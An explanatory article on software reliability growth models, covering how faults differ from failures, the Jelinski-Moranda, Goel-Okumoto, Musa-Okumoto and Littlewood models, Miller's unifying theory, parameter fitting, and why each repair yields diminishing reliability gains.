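# Software reliability growth models and diminishing returns from fault removal

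## Faults, failures and how reliability is measured

A software reliability growth model is a statistical model of how a program's failure rate falls as people find and repair its faults. Engineers fit a growth model to a record of when a program failed, then use it to estimate how reliable the program is now and how much more testing it would need to reach a given target. *Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002), following a 1991 American standard, defines reliability as the probability that software will run without failure for a specified period in a specified environment.

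Researchers in the field have repeatedly observed diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report that in their own work later gains in reliability consistently took proportionally longer testing than earlier ones. We need to distinguish faults from failures, which are both called "bugs" in ordinary speech, to understand why this happens and how close repair can bring a program to the failure rates that aircraft designers ask for.

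### Faults and failures

A failure is an event in which a system's output departs from what is required. A fault is the flaw in the program that causes failures on some inputs. For example, a program that counts the days between two dates might treat every fourth year as a leap year. The Gregorian calendar drops the leap day in century years not divisible by 400, so 1900 had no 29 February. The fault is in the program from the day it is written, but the program still gives the right answer for two dates in 1995 and 2005. For 1 January 1890 to 1 January 1910, its answer is always one day too high. A library that uses the program to work out overdue loans will see no failure before 2100, while a genealogist might see several in an afternoon.

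Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, count even a correct answer as a failure if it arrives later than the requirements allow. Lyu permits "defect" as a loose word for either a fault or a failure where the difference doesn't matter. The difference matters a great deal for reliability, because the number of faults in a program can differ greatly from the number of failures its users meet.

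### Why a deterministic program fails at random times

Probability applies to software failures even though the leap-year program always does the same thing with the same two dates. Littlewood and Strigini (2000) explain why in *Software Reliability and Dependability*. Engineers call software failures "systematic", but the word describes only how a fault turns into a failure. If a program fails once on a particular combination of input, stored state and timing, it will fail on that combination again until somebody removes the fault. The time of the next failure is still uncertain, because nobody can fully predict the program's future inputs and nobody knows its remaining faults, since known faults would be fixed.

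Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, draw this as a picture. Every possible input is a point in a space, and fault number i covers a region of that space, Dᵢ, made up of the inputs on which it causes a failure. Using the program amounts to landing on one point after another, on some points far more often than on others. A failure happens when an input lands inside a region. The per-fault rate λᵢ, which is the failure rate that one fault contributes while it remains in the program, is then a sum:

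λᵢ = Σ P(j), taken over all inputs j in Dᵢ

where P(j) is the probability per unit of time that use of the program selects input j. If one input in a million falls in a fault's region and the program handles 10,000 inputs an hour, that fault has a rate of 0.01 failures per hour. A large region that users rarely enter and a tiny one that they enter constantly can have the same rate.

Lyu calls the region a fault's "fail set" and cautions that an input can execute the faulty instructions and still produce the right output. Any request to the date program that involves a leap year depends on the faulty rule, but the output is wrong only when the interval spans the end of February in a year like 1900.

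While no faults are removed, a program's failure rate, λ, is the sum of its per-fault rates, provided that failures from different faults are independent. This is not strictly true, since one fault can stop the program from reaching code that contains another. Lyu treats this as a secondary effect and cites a 1979 check in which John Musa, a Bell Laboratories engineer, found no significant correlation in the failure data of 15 projects.

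Bishop (1993), in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, plotted two-dimensional slices of the input space around points where two Fortran programs failed. The programs came from an experiment on software diversity and were both written to perform the same reactor shutdown function. All 30 faults he analysed occupied contiguous regions, often angular and elongated. One fault caused a failure in only about one execution in 10,000 but still filled a large part of the input range in some slices, because it depended on just one or two input variables. Bishop warns that these faults are not typical of those left in software already in service, because the application was fairly simple and many of the faults were large ones that the developers had caught early.

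### Failure rates and waiting times

The failure rate λ is the expected number of failures per unit of use, and the unit always needs stating. Hours are common, but Musa's *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* also lists "natural" units such as transactions, telephone calls and queries. The mean time to failure (MTTF) is the average running time until the next failure.

The usual mathematical description of failures in a program that nobody is changing is the Poisson process, which also serves for calls arriving at a switchboard. Its premises are that failures occur at a constant average rate and that what has happened so far has no bearing on what happens next. Cut a period of t hours into n short slices. Each slice has a chance of about λt/n of containing a failure, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter this tends to

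P(no failure in t hours) = e^(−λt)

which is the exponential distribution of waiting times. Its mean is 1/λ, so at a constant rate the MTTF is simply the failure rate turned upside down. The number of failures in t hours has mean λt, and the probability of exactly k of them is e^(−λt)(λt)ᵏ/k!.

At a constant rate of 0.01 failures per hour, the mean time to failure (MTTF) is 100 hours, and the chance of running for 100 hours without failure is e^(−0.01 × 100) = e⁻¹, or about 37%. A program is therefore more likely than not to fail before its MTTF. Half of all runs fail within about 69 hours, but a few much longer runs raise the mean to 100. The chance of failure in the next hour doesn't depend on how long the program has already run, so a program that has just run for 100 hours without failing still has a 37% chance of lasting another 100. The formula also applies to a single fault. A fault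 that causes 0.01 failures per hour has a 37% chance of going unnoticed through 100 hours of testing.

Some systems act only on demand. Each demand is naturally modelled as a draw from an urn, with the same small chance p of failure, so the chance of n demands without failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. According to *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, this approach has been successful in assessing protection systems at British nuclear power plants.

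Bishop tested on his reactor programs whether failures occur at a constant rate. When he picked every input at random from its whole range, the times between failures fitted a constant rate at the 95% confidence level. Because sensor readings in a real plant drift, he also ran tests in which each input changed in small random steps. The chance of failure was then highest just after a failure and fell as the run of successes lengthened, because the inputs were moving away from the region that had caused the failure. It levelled off once the inputs had time to cross their full range, which takes about 100 steps if each step is a tenth of the range. A constant rate therefore describes long and varied use fairly well, but it poorly describes the minutes after a control program fails.

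The failure rate λ is no longer constant once people start repairing faults. The standard extension, the nonhomogeneous Poisson process, lets λ vary with time. The expected number of failures up to time t is then the area under the curve of λ. Many of the best-known growth models are in effect proposals for the shape of that curve.

### The record that a growth model needs

A program's failure rate depends on how it is used. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs that a system receives in real use, and a change of profile changes the failure rate even if the code stays the same, as the example of the library and the genealogist shows. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that the reliability of an operating system differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.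 To forecast reliability in service, testers therefore have to choose test inputs with the same frequencies as in the operational profile. Some testers limit repetition instead, to find faults sooner. Musa and Ackerman describe a project that did this and took the failure rate in operation to be half the rate measured in test.

The time between failures can be measured in calendar time or in execution time, which is the time a processor spends running the program. Musa and Ackerman print part of that project's test log. The first failure came after 3 seconds of execution on day 1, and the second after another 30 seconds, on day 2. The third took a further 113 seconds of execution, which the testers did not reach until day 9. Calendar time makes the program look reliable during that week, but it had hardly run. By the 98th failure, on day 73, it had run for 11.03 hours in total, including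 half an hour since the previous failure. The growth model they fitted estimates that the failure rate fell from about 13 per hour of execution at the start to 0.85 at the end, so the MTTF rose from under five minutes to about 70.

Testers produce a failure log by running the program until it fails and recording the execution time since the previous failure. Programmers then look for the fault responsible and change the code, and the testers run the program again. The only data the growth model uses about the program are the times between failures.

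Most growth models assume perfect repair, meaning that a fix removes the fault behind a failure and changes nothing else. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is in principle no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. They add in their 2000 paper that the British nuclear industry avoids this risk by treating any changed program as a new one that must demonstrate its reliability from scratch.

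Engineers have to repair a trained model differently, because its behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data instead of written instructions. There is usually no faulty line to correct, so they gather and label examples like the ones the model got wrong and retrain it on them. Retraining changes parameters that also affect the model's answers to other inputs.

### A scale of reliability levels

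Failure rates in this field span many powers of ten, and the smaller ones are easier to picture for a fleet than for a single machine. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the probability of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years is about 0.1. That implies about 100 million flying hours in total, which is also the basis for the last column below.

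| Failures per hour | MTTF in continuous running | Expected failures in 100 million fleet hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 6 weeks | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 11 years | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 years | 10 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 years | 1 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 110,000 years | 0.1 |

The top row covers ordinary software. *Experiences with Software Reliability Measurement* (1989), from Bell Laboratories, gives failures per thousand hours of execution as a common measure of reliability. The HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats a control system as safety-related, with the obligations that follow, if its owner claims a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour to show that a risk is tolerable. The HSE accepts no claim below 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, even for high-integrity systems in continuous use.

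Aviation uses named bands for the probability of a failure condition per flight hour. According to the training firm Sofema Aviation (2024), a condition is "probable" above 10⁻⁵, "remote" from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁷, "extremely remote" from 10⁻⁷ down to 10⁻⁹, and "extremely improbable" at 10⁻⁹ or less. Lectromec's *Principles of EWIS System Safety*, a guide to aircraft wiring safety, describes a remote condition as one that is unlikely to occur on any given aircraft in its lifetime but may occur several times in the life of a fleet.

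According to *AMJ 25.1309*, European regulators derived the figure of 10⁻⁹ by dividing a tolerable risk of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour equally among the failure conditions that could prevent safe flight and landing. The International Federation of Airworthiness says the regulators assumed 100 such conditions. The version of the requirement that Littlewood and Strigini quoted in 1993 excluded software faults. They thought it unreasonable to exempt software wherever engineers treat the other risks numerically.

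Some software seems to have come near these levels. In their 2000 paper, Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate of 4 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for potentially safety-related functions in certain control and monitoring systems, and a tentative range of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ for some avionics software. Both estimates were possible only after the software had been in service for a very long time. Showing in advance that a new program will be as reliable is much harder.

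Failure rates per hour cannot be compared directly with other measures of reliability. Some nuclear protection systems must have a failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁴ per demand. If the plant needs the system once a year, that is one failure to act in 10,000 years, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is only about ten times 10⁻⁹. Availability is the fraction of time a system is working, and it does not show how often the system fails. AT&T's 4ESS telephone switches were out of service for less than two hours in 40 years, which could mean one long outage or many short ones.

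### Origins

Reliability growth modelling began with hardware, and Lyu traces it to a model that Northrop Aircraft developed in 1956 for complex systems whose engineers kept changing the design to make them more reliable. Jelinski and Moranda applied the idea to software in 1972. Their model assumes that a program starts with a fixed but unknown number of faults and that the times between failures are exponentially distributed. Littlewood and Verrall (1973) kept the exponential times but treated the failure rate as uncertain, with its own probability distribution. Until 1975, everyone in the field measured time by the calendar. Musa (1975), in *A theory of software reliability and its application*, used execution time instead, then converted it back into calendar time so that managers could draw up a schedule for reaching a target MTTF. According to Lyu, this change simplified the models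 and improved their predictions. *Reliability Growth* (2015), the National Research Council's review of reliability methods for American defence systems, finds software reliability growth models of limited use, at best, for predicting the reliability of software still in development, mainly because corrections sometimes introduce new defects.

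## Theory: growth models with a limited or an unlimited supply of failures

Growth models differ mainly in their assumption about how far the failure rate λ falls when programmers fix one more fault. This assumption also determines how many failures are still to come. In a finite-failure model, the expected number of failures has an upper limit however long the program runs, so testing can in principle exhaust the supply. In an infinite-failure model, failures accumulate without limit, though ever more slowly. The failure rate falls towards zero in both kinds of model, and both can fit the same early test data, but their estimates of how much testing a program needs can differ by a factor of 80.

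### Equal faults

The Jelinski-Moranda growth model of 1972 makes these assumptions:

- The program starts with N faults. N is fixed, but nobody knows it.
- Every fault has the same per-fault rate, φ, for as long as it stays in the program.
- The waits between failures are independent of one another and follow exponential distributions.
- Repair is perfect and follows immediately after each failure.

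Before the i-th failure, i − 1 faults have gone and N − i + 1 remain, each contributing φ to the total. The failure rate at that stage is therefore

λᵢ = φ(N − i + 1)

and the average wait for the i-th failure is 1/λᵢ. Take a program with 70 faults, each with a rate of 1/7 per hour. It starts at 10 failures per hour, so the first failure takes six minutes on average. After 50 repairs the rate is 20/7, or 2.86 per hour, and the average wait is 21 minutes. The last fault takes seven hours to show itself. Adding up all 70 waits gives about 34 hours of testing, after which the program is perfect.

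The expected number of failures by a given time follows from the exponential formula. One particular fault escapes detection for t hours with probability e^(−φt), so testers have found it by then with probability 1 − e^(−φt). For N faults the expected number of failures, written m(t), is

m(t) = N(1 − e^(−φt))

The Goel-Okumoto growth model has the same curve but treats failures as a nonhomogeneous Poisson process. Pai (2002), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Models*, lists its assumptions. The number of failures in a short interval is on average proportional to the expected number of undetected faults, the counts in separate intervals are independent, and repair is immediate and perfect. If a is the number of failures expected in unlimited time and b is the per-fault rate, the proportionality assumption is

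dm/dt = b(a − m)

With no failures at the start, the solution is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)), and so λ(t) = ab e^(−bt)

N in the Jelinski-Moranda model is a whole number of faults, whereas a in the Goel-Okumoto model is an average and can be a fraction, such as 70.4. In the Jelinski-Moranda model, the failure rate stays constant until the next failure and then drops by φ. In the Goel-Okumoto model, it falls continuously over time, whether or not a failure has just occurred. Van Pul observes in *A General Introduction to Software Reliability* that this rate does not depend on the debugging at all. The Goel-Okumoto model has the practical advantage of requiring only a count of failures for each test period, while the Jelinski-Moranda model requires each time between failures.

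Musa's basic execution-time model has this curve too, with time measured on the processor. If λ₀ is the initial failure rate and ν₀ the total number of failures expected in unlimited execution time, then

λ = λ₀(1 − m/ν₀), or as a function of execution time, λ(τ) = λ₀e^(−λ₀τ/ν₀)

Musa and Ackerman state its assumptions more loosely than the other two sets. The operational profile stays the same, and every failure leads to an attempt at correction. The attempt may be imperfect, and it may come later if repeats of the same failure aren't counted in the meantime. On average, each correction lowers the failure rate by the same amount. Musa also split the per-fault rate into two factors, φ = fK. The factor f is the number of times per hour that the processor could run straight through the program, and K, the fault exposure ratio, is the average number of failures that one remaining fault causes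 in one such pass. An engineer who knows the program's size, the processor's speed and a typical value of K can then estimate the curve before testing starts.

All three growth models assume that the fiftieth repair lowers the failure rate as much as the first. Littlewood and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, find this implausible. Even programmers who are certain that a fix has worked don't know how much the fault contributed to the failure rate.

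### Unequal faults

Littlewood (1981), in *Stochastic Reliability-Growth*, kept the fixed number of faults but gave each of them its own rate, r. These rates come from a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities, in which the relative frequency of a rate r is proportional to

r^(α−1) e^(−βr)

The mean rate is α/β. The faults have nearly equal rates when α is large, but when α is small, a few have high rates and many have low ones.

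A fault with rate r escapes t hours of testing with probability e^(−rt), so large faults rarely survive for long. Multiplying the frequency above by this probability gives the rates of the faults that testers have not yet found. The result is r^(α−1)e^(−(β+t)r), which is another gamma distribution with β + t in place of β. A surviving fault therefore has an average rate of α/(β + t), and before the i-th failure the program's rate is

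λ = (N − i + 1) × α/(β + t)

The first factor drops with each repair. The second falls continuously, because the longer a fault has stayed hidden, the smaller it probably is. Averaging the chance of survival over all the faults gives (β/(β + t))^α, so

m(t) = N[1 − (β/(β + t))^α]

Suppose the program with 70 faults still starts at 10 failures per hour but has α = 1 and β = 7 hours. The average fault has the same rate as before, 1/7 per hour. Testers now need 17.5 hours to find 50 faults, compared with about 9 if all faults had equal rates. But by then the failure rate has fallen to 0.82 per hour, compared with 2.86 for equal rates. The first 50 repairs have removed 92% of the original rate, and most of the 20 remaining faults have low rates.

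A gamma distribution is convenient because testing turns one gamma distribution into another, but nothing about programming requires it. Van Pul calls the choice rather ad hoc.

### An unlimited supply of failures

Duane's power law comes from hardware testing. It treats failures as a nonhomogeneous Poisson process with

m(t) = kt^b and λ(t) = kbt^(b−1), where 0 < b < 1

The power law has no rule for what a single repair does, and Littlewood and Sofer describe it as an empirical postulate. If b = 1/2, seeing twice as many failures takes four times as much testing, and cutting the failure rate to a tenth takes a hundred times as much. The expected failure rate is infinite when testing begins, so the law can only describe a program that has already run for a while.

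Moranda later proposed a geometric model, in which each repair removes a fixed fraction of whatever failure rate is left. The waits are again independent and exponential, but the rate before the i-th failure is

λᵢ = Dk^(i−1), where D is the initial rate and 0 < k < 1

If each repair multiplies the failure rate by k = 0.975, the first repair lowers a rate of 10 failures per hour by 0.25, and the fifty-first lowers it by only 0.07. The rate never reaches zero, so the model places no limit on the total number of failures.

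Musa and Okumoto (1984), in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*, turned the same idea into a Poisson process. Their growth model assumes that some faults cause failures more often than others and that the improvement per repair declines exponentially on average. Musa and Ackerman recommend it in particular when users enter some inputs far more often than others. If m failures have occurred, the rate is

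λ = λ₀e^(−θm)

where θ is roughly the fraction of the remaining rate that one repair removes. Since λ is also the speed at which m grows, dm/dt = λ₀e^(−θm). Moving the exponential to the other side gives e^(θm)dm = λ₀dt, and integrating both sides from zero gives (e^(θm) − 1)/θ = λ₀t. Hence

m(t) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θt) and λ(t) = λ₀/(1 + λ₀θt)

The logarithm has no upper limit, but it grows slowly. Once testing is well under way, each tenfold increase in total time adds about 2.3/θ failures.

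Littlewood and Verrall's growth model of 1973 makes the effect of a repair uncertain. The wait before the i-th failure is exponential, but its rate is itself a random quantity, from a gamma distribution with shape α and scale ψ(i). The average rate is α/ψ(i), and ψ(i) increases with i, so the program tends to improve. Pai relates ψ to the quality of the programmers and the difficulty of the task. Averaging over the possible rates gives the probability that the wait exceeds t hours:

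P(Tᵢ > t) = (ψ(i)/(ψ(i) + t))^α

This is a Pareto distribution, which makes very long waits more likely than an exponential distribution with the same mean.

The gamma distributions of the failure rate before and after a repair overlap, so a repair can make the program worse. For example, with α = 2, a repair that lowers the average rate by a tenth has a 46% chance of raising the actual rate. The growth model thus allows for imperfect repair, although it does not separately describe how programmers introduce new faults.

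Littlewood and Verrall let ψ(i) grow in proportion to either i or i². When it grows in proportion to i, so does the average wait, and the total time to the n-th failure grows roughly as n². The number of failures therefore grows as the square root of time, as under Duane's law with b = 1/2.

### Miller's common family

These growth models look like rival theories of debugging. Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, showed that most of them are the same theory with different assumptions about the sizes of the faults. He assumed that each fault has a constant rate λᵢ, that faults cause failures independently, and that programmers remove a fault the first time it causes a failure. Each fault then has an exponential waiting time of its own, and the failure log is simply the list of these times in order. Statisticians call sorted values "order statistics",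 which explains the name. Adding up the contributions of the faults gives

m(t) = Σ(1 − e^(−λᵢt)) and λ(t) = Σλᵢe^(−λᵢt)

Choosing a growth model then amounts to choosing a list of per-fault rates. The list can be infinitely long if the rates add up to a finite total. No real program has infinitely many faults, but Miller proved that a long finite list and an infinite one can produce nearly the same failure times.

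He then took a single formula for the list, in which the expected number of faults with rates near r is proportional to r^(α−1)e^(−βr). This is Littlewood's gamma curve, except that α can now be zero or negative, down to −1. When α is positive the number of faults is finite. When α is zero or less, the curve rises so steeply near r = 0 that the number of faults is infinite, although almost all of them are so small that their combined rate over any range near zero is still finite. For every α the program's failure rate has the same form,

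λ(t) = C/(β + t)^(1+α)

where C is a constant. The value of α decides which of the earlier growth models results.

| α | Growth model | Failure rate falls as | Testing needed for a further tenfold fall, once t is much larger than β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tends to infinity, with α/β = b | Jelinski-Moranda, Goel-Okumoto, Musa's basic | e^(−bt) | 2.3/b more hours |
| 1 | Littlewood | 1/(β + t)² | A new total of about 3.2 times the hours so far |
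| 0 | Musa-Okumoto | 1/(β + t) | A new total of 10 times the hours so far |
| −1/2, with β = 0 | Duane, b = 1/2 | 1/√t | A new total of 100 times the hours so far |

The last column holds at any stage for the Jelinski-Moranda, Goel-Okumoto and Musa rows, because an exponential curve takes the same time to fall by each factor of ten. The other parameter, β, works like hours of earlier testing. If testers run a program for 20 hours before they start their log, the remaining faults still fit the formula, with β larger by 20. Duane's law is the case with no earlier testing (β = 0), where the starting rate is infinite, and a positive β makes that rate finite.

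Littlewood and Verrall's growth model and Moranda's geometric model fall outside the family because their waits between failures are independent. If faults have unequal rates, the later waits are linked because they all depend on which faults appeared first. When a small fault happens to cause an early failure, the large ones remain, and the next several waits all tend to be shorter. Miller found that with three or more faults, the waits can be independent only if all the rates are equal. The curves can still be very close. If ψ(i) grows by a constant percentage with each failure, Littlewood and Verrall's waits approximate those of the Musa-Okumoto growth model.

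Miller's premises are also approximations. He reports that G. E. Migneault, at a NASA laboratory, saw a program with two faults fail at a higher rate than the combined rates of two versions with one fault each. The premises also require a steady pattern of use, and the waits between failures are no longer exponential if the inputs change systematically over time.

The unification implies that no statistical test on a single failure log can distinguish the Jelinski-Moranda model from the Goel-Okumoto model. Suppose testing stops at hour s, after n failures. Under either model's assumptions, the n failure times behave like n independent draws from the same distribution, put in order. The models differ only in whether the total number of faults is fixed or drawn from a Poisson distribution, and a single program provides only one total. Their forecasts may still differ slightly because the formulas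 for fitting them differ.

Finite and infinite supplies of failures are almost as hard to tell apart. The curves change smoothly as α passes through zero, so a program with α = 0.05 and a finite number of faults produces logs very like those of a program with α = 0 and an infinite number. Miller points out that the Musa-Okumoto growth model could fit data from the first program better than Littlewood's model, even though Littlewood's is the true one. He suggested treating the whole family as a single model.

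If a team debugged many copies of the same program separately, with different random inputs, it could estimate the individual per-fault rates as precisely as it liked. Van Pul remarks that this takes so much time that people rarely do it outside research, and a software company normally has only one log.

### Fitting a growth model to a failure log

The usual way to fit a growth model is maximum likelihood. For any values of its parameters, the model assigns a probability to the log that the testers recorded (strictly, a probability density, because times are continuous). This number is the likelihood of those values, and the method picks the values with the highest likelihood.

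For the Jelinski-Moranda growth model the calculation has two steps. Suppose first that N is known. A wait of tᵢ hours with N − i + 1 faults in the program amounts to (N − i + 1)tᵢ fault-hours of exposure, and the best estimate of φ is the number of failures divided by the total fault-hours:

φ = n / Σ(N − i + 1)tᵢ

Putting this back into the likelihood leaves an equation for N alone. Spreij (1985), in *Parameter Estimation for a Specific Software Reliability Model*, writes it as

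Σ 1/(N − i + 1) = n/(N − ζ), where ζ = Σ(i − 1)tᵢ / Σtᵢ

and the sums run over the n failures so far. The quantity ζ is the average number of repairs that the testers had already made, taken over all the hours of testing. It carries everything that the log can contribute to the estimate of N. If the waits lengthen as repairs accumulate, most of the hours fall late in the log and ζ is high. If the waits show no trend, ζ is close to (n − 1)/2.

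The equation has a finite solution only if ζ is greater than (n − 1)/2. Otherwise the likelihood keeps rising as N goes to infinity and φ shrinks to zero, with their product staying finite. The best fit is then a constant failure rate. That is reasonable if the program isn't improving, but it also happens when the program is improving exactly as the growth model assumes. With 1,000 equal faults, ten repairs lower the failure rate by only 1%, while individual exponential waits commonly range from a tenth of their mean to twice the mean, which hides the trend. Spreij calculated that for large programs early in testing, the estimate of N will be infinite about half the time.

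He also applied the method to a log of 40 failures from the Dutch national aerospace laboratory. The estimate of the total changed wildly as failures came in:

| Failures so far | Estimated total | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 123 | Infinite or very large |
| 14 | 16 | 60 |
| 20 | 111 | Infinite or very large |
| 30 | 39 | 113 |
| 40 | 47 | 69 |

After 14 failures, the estimated number of remaining faults was two, but testers went on to see at least 26 more failures. The upper limit of 60 was a better guide than the estimate, but many of the upper limits calculated over the course of those later failures were infinite.

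Littlewood and Sofer explain the instability with a graph. In the Jelinski-Moranda growth model, the failure rate plotted against the number of repairs is a straight line. It starts at Nφ on the vertical axis and falls by φ per repair until it meets the horizontal axis at N. The data all lie towards the left, so they fix the starting height fairly well. But estimating N requires extending the line to zero, and a small error in the slope moves that endpoint a long way. For a program that starts at 10 failures per hour, a slope of 1/7 per repair gives an N of 70, while a slope 20% shallower gives 88 and one 20% steeper gives 58.

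Chance errors of this kind should make some estimates too high and others too low, but Littlewood and Sofer found that the estimates were usually too low. In some of Musa's failure logs, the estimated total equalled the number of failures so far, which would mean that the program had no faults left. In one log this happened at every failure from the 25th onwards, and each time another failure followed. In another it lasted from the 76th failure to the 99th. A likely reason is that some faults cause failures more often than others. The first repairs remove the faults that cause failures most often, so the failure rate drops steeply at first, and a straight line through the steep part reaches zero too soon.

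Their remedy was to estimate the initial rate Nφ and the step φ, instead of N and φ, and to treat both as uncertain, each with its own probability distribution. This gives a probability that the program is perfect instead of a flat statement that it is. The method still assumes that all faults are equal, and they regarded changing that assumption as the next task.

Growth models with more parameters create further estimation problems. The likelihood equations of Littlewood's growth model, for example, can have several solutions, and an engineer must then decide which one to trust. Van Pul devotes a chapter of *Statistical Analysis of Software Reliability Models* (1993) to the model for this reason.

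The estimate of the total is steadier once most of the failures have occurred. Musa and Ackerman fitted Musa's basic model to their log of 98 failures and estimated a total of 105, with 95% confidence limits of 101 and 115. Those limits allow for chance variation around the fitted curve, but not for the possibility that the curve is the wrong kind and the number of failures has no upper limit.

### Two forecasts from the same fifty failures

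A worked comparison shows how much depends on the kind of curve. Let the Goel-Okumoto growth model have a = 70 and b = 1/7 per hour, which gives the same average curve as the 70 equal faults above. Let the Musa-Okumoto growth model have λ₀ = 10 per hour and θ = 0.025. Both start at 10 failures per hour. After 50 failures they have rates of

10 × (1 − 50/70) = 2.86 and 10 × e^(−0.025 × 50) = 2.87

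so they agree almost exactly about how reliable the program now is. Suppose that the customer wants a failure rate of 0.01 per hour. The Goel-Okumoto rate reaches that level when 10e^(−t/7) = 0.01, so t = 7 × ln 1,000, or about 48 hours from the start of testing. The Musa-Okumoto rate reaches it when 10/(1 + t/4) = 0.01, which gives t = 4 × 999, or about 4,000 hours. That is two days of continuous running in one case and five and a half months in the other.

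| Hours of testing | Failures, Goel-Okumoto | Failures, Musa-Okumoto | Rate per hour, Goel-Okumoto | Rate per hour, Musa-Okumoto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36 | 32 | 4.90 | 4.44 |
| 10 | 53 | 50 | 2.40 | 2.86 |
| 15 | 62 | 62 | 1.17 | 2.11 |
| 20 | 66 | 72 | 0.57 | 1.67 |
| 48 | 70 | 103 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 70 | 276 | Practically 0 | 0.01 |

The forecasts differ because they rest on different assumptions about the faults that remain after 50 failures. In the Goel-Okumoto model, 20 faults remain, each as easy to find as the first 50 were. By hour 48 the expected number left is 0.07. The failure rate of 0.01 per hour is an average over a 93% chance that the program is perfect and a 7% chance that at least one fault remains and the rate is 1/7 per hour or more. In the Musa-Okumoto model, the team has to find another 226 faults, most of them far harder to find than any it has seen. Littlewood's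 model with α = 1, in which 70 unequal faults start from the same total rate, gives an intermediate forecast of about 214 hours.

The two curves are hard to tell apart from early data. Their expected failure counts differ by at most four during the first 14 hours. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, which is between six and seven failures when the mean is about 45. If the Goel-Okumoto curve is the true one, a ten-hour log is typically about 1.3 times as likely under it as under the other, and more than one log in three fits the wrong curve better. By hour 20 the typical ratio is about 15, but by then a manager who trusted the Goel-Okumoto forecast would think the work was nearly done.

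In practice engineers must fit the parameters, which makes the wrong curve look even better. Suppose that failures follow the Musa-Okumoto curve exactly, and that an engineer fits the Goel-Okumoto model by maximum likelihood. After 10 hours and 50 failures, the estimated total number of failures is 70. After 20 hours and 72 failures it is 86, and after 40 hours and 96 failures it is 106. The estimate always stays slightly above the count, so few failures seem to remain at every stage. Littlewood and Sofer found the same pattern in Musa's logs.

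Miller (1991), in *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability*, concluded that forecasts based on any single family of curves cannot be justified. He and Ariela Sofer looked instead for a property shared by every curve in his theory. The failure rate falls, its fall slows down, the slowing slows down, and so on through every higher derivative. Mathematicians call such a curve completely monotone. The failure rate must have this property if use is random and steady and repair is perfect, and virtually any curve with this property could describe the failure rate of some program.

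Their method divides the test period into equal intervals, calculates a raw failure rate for each, and finds the nearest sequence of rates whose successive differences alternate in sign. They apply the rule only to the first three or four orders of difference, because higher orders have little effect and make the computation unstable. The same rule limits how the sequence can continue. If the program's failure rate at hour 10 is 2.86 per hour and is falling by 0.2 each hour, it can't fall any faster later, so the lowest possible path is a straight line that reaches zero at about hour 24. The rate can't rise either, so with only the first two orders of difference the highest possible path stays at 2.86. Adding the third order, with the curvature that the Musa-Okumoto curve has at hour 10, lowers the upper limit to about 2.1. The 48-hour and 4,000-hour forecasts both lie within these limits.

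## Theory: why each repair gains less than the last

Nobody knows the rates of the faults that remain in a program, but some conclusions hold whatever those rates are. They follow from Miller's sum for the expected failure rate, in which e^(−λᵢt) is the chance that fault i is still there after t hours:

λ(t) = Σ λᵢe^(−λᵢt)

Suppose a program has three faults, which cause failures at rates of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 per hour. The first failure takes 54 minutes on average, and there is a 90% chance that the largest fault causes it. If testers find the faults in order of size, the first repair lowers the failure rate by 1 per hour. The next failure then takes nine hours on average, and the second repair lowers the rate by only 0.1. The last fault takes another 100 hours on average to appear, and removing it lowers the rate by 0.01. Each repair lowers the rate by a tenth as much as the one before and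 takes about ten times as long to reach, so the gain per hour of testing falls by a factor of about 100 each time.

In general, fault i causes the next failure with probability λᵢ/λ, and removing it lowers the failure rate by λᵢ. The expected gain from the next repair is therefore Σλᵢ²/λ, summed over the remaining faults. Failures arrive at λ per hour, so the expected gain per hour of testing is Σλᵢ². Squaring gives the large faults most of the weight. In the example, the largest fault accounts for 90% of the failure rate at the start but 99% of the expected gain from an hour of testing. If all faults have the same rate, every repair gains the same amount, but the gain per hour still falls because the waits between failures lengthen.

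### The most that N faults can contribute

Bishop and Bloomfield used this sum to limit a program's failure rate without knowing any of the per-fault rates. After t hours of use, a large fault has probably gone and a very small one hardly matters, so some size in between must contribute the most. The derivative of λe^(−λt) with respect to λ is

e^(−λt)(1 − λt)

which is zero when λ = 1/t. At that rate the contribution is 1/(et), where e is about 2.718, and no fault of any other size can contribute more. The figures for three possible faults after 1,000 hours are:

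| Per-fault rate, per hour | Chance that the fault is still there | Expected contribution to the failure rate, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 0.0000005 |
| 0.001 | 37% | 0.00037 |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 0.00009 |

Adding up the limits for N faults gives the bound for the whole program:

λ(t) ≤ N/(et)

With 100 faults and 1,000 hours of use, the failure rate is at most 0.037 per hour, or an MTTF of 27 hours. Guaranteeing a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour in this way would take 100/(e × 10⁻⁹), or about 3.7 × 10¹⁰ hours, which is 4.2 million years of continuous running. Starting with 10 faults instead of 100 would cut this to 420,000 years. Bishop and Bloomfield see this link between the initial number of faults and reliability as a numerical justification for safety standards that require careful production methods and restrict a program's complexity.

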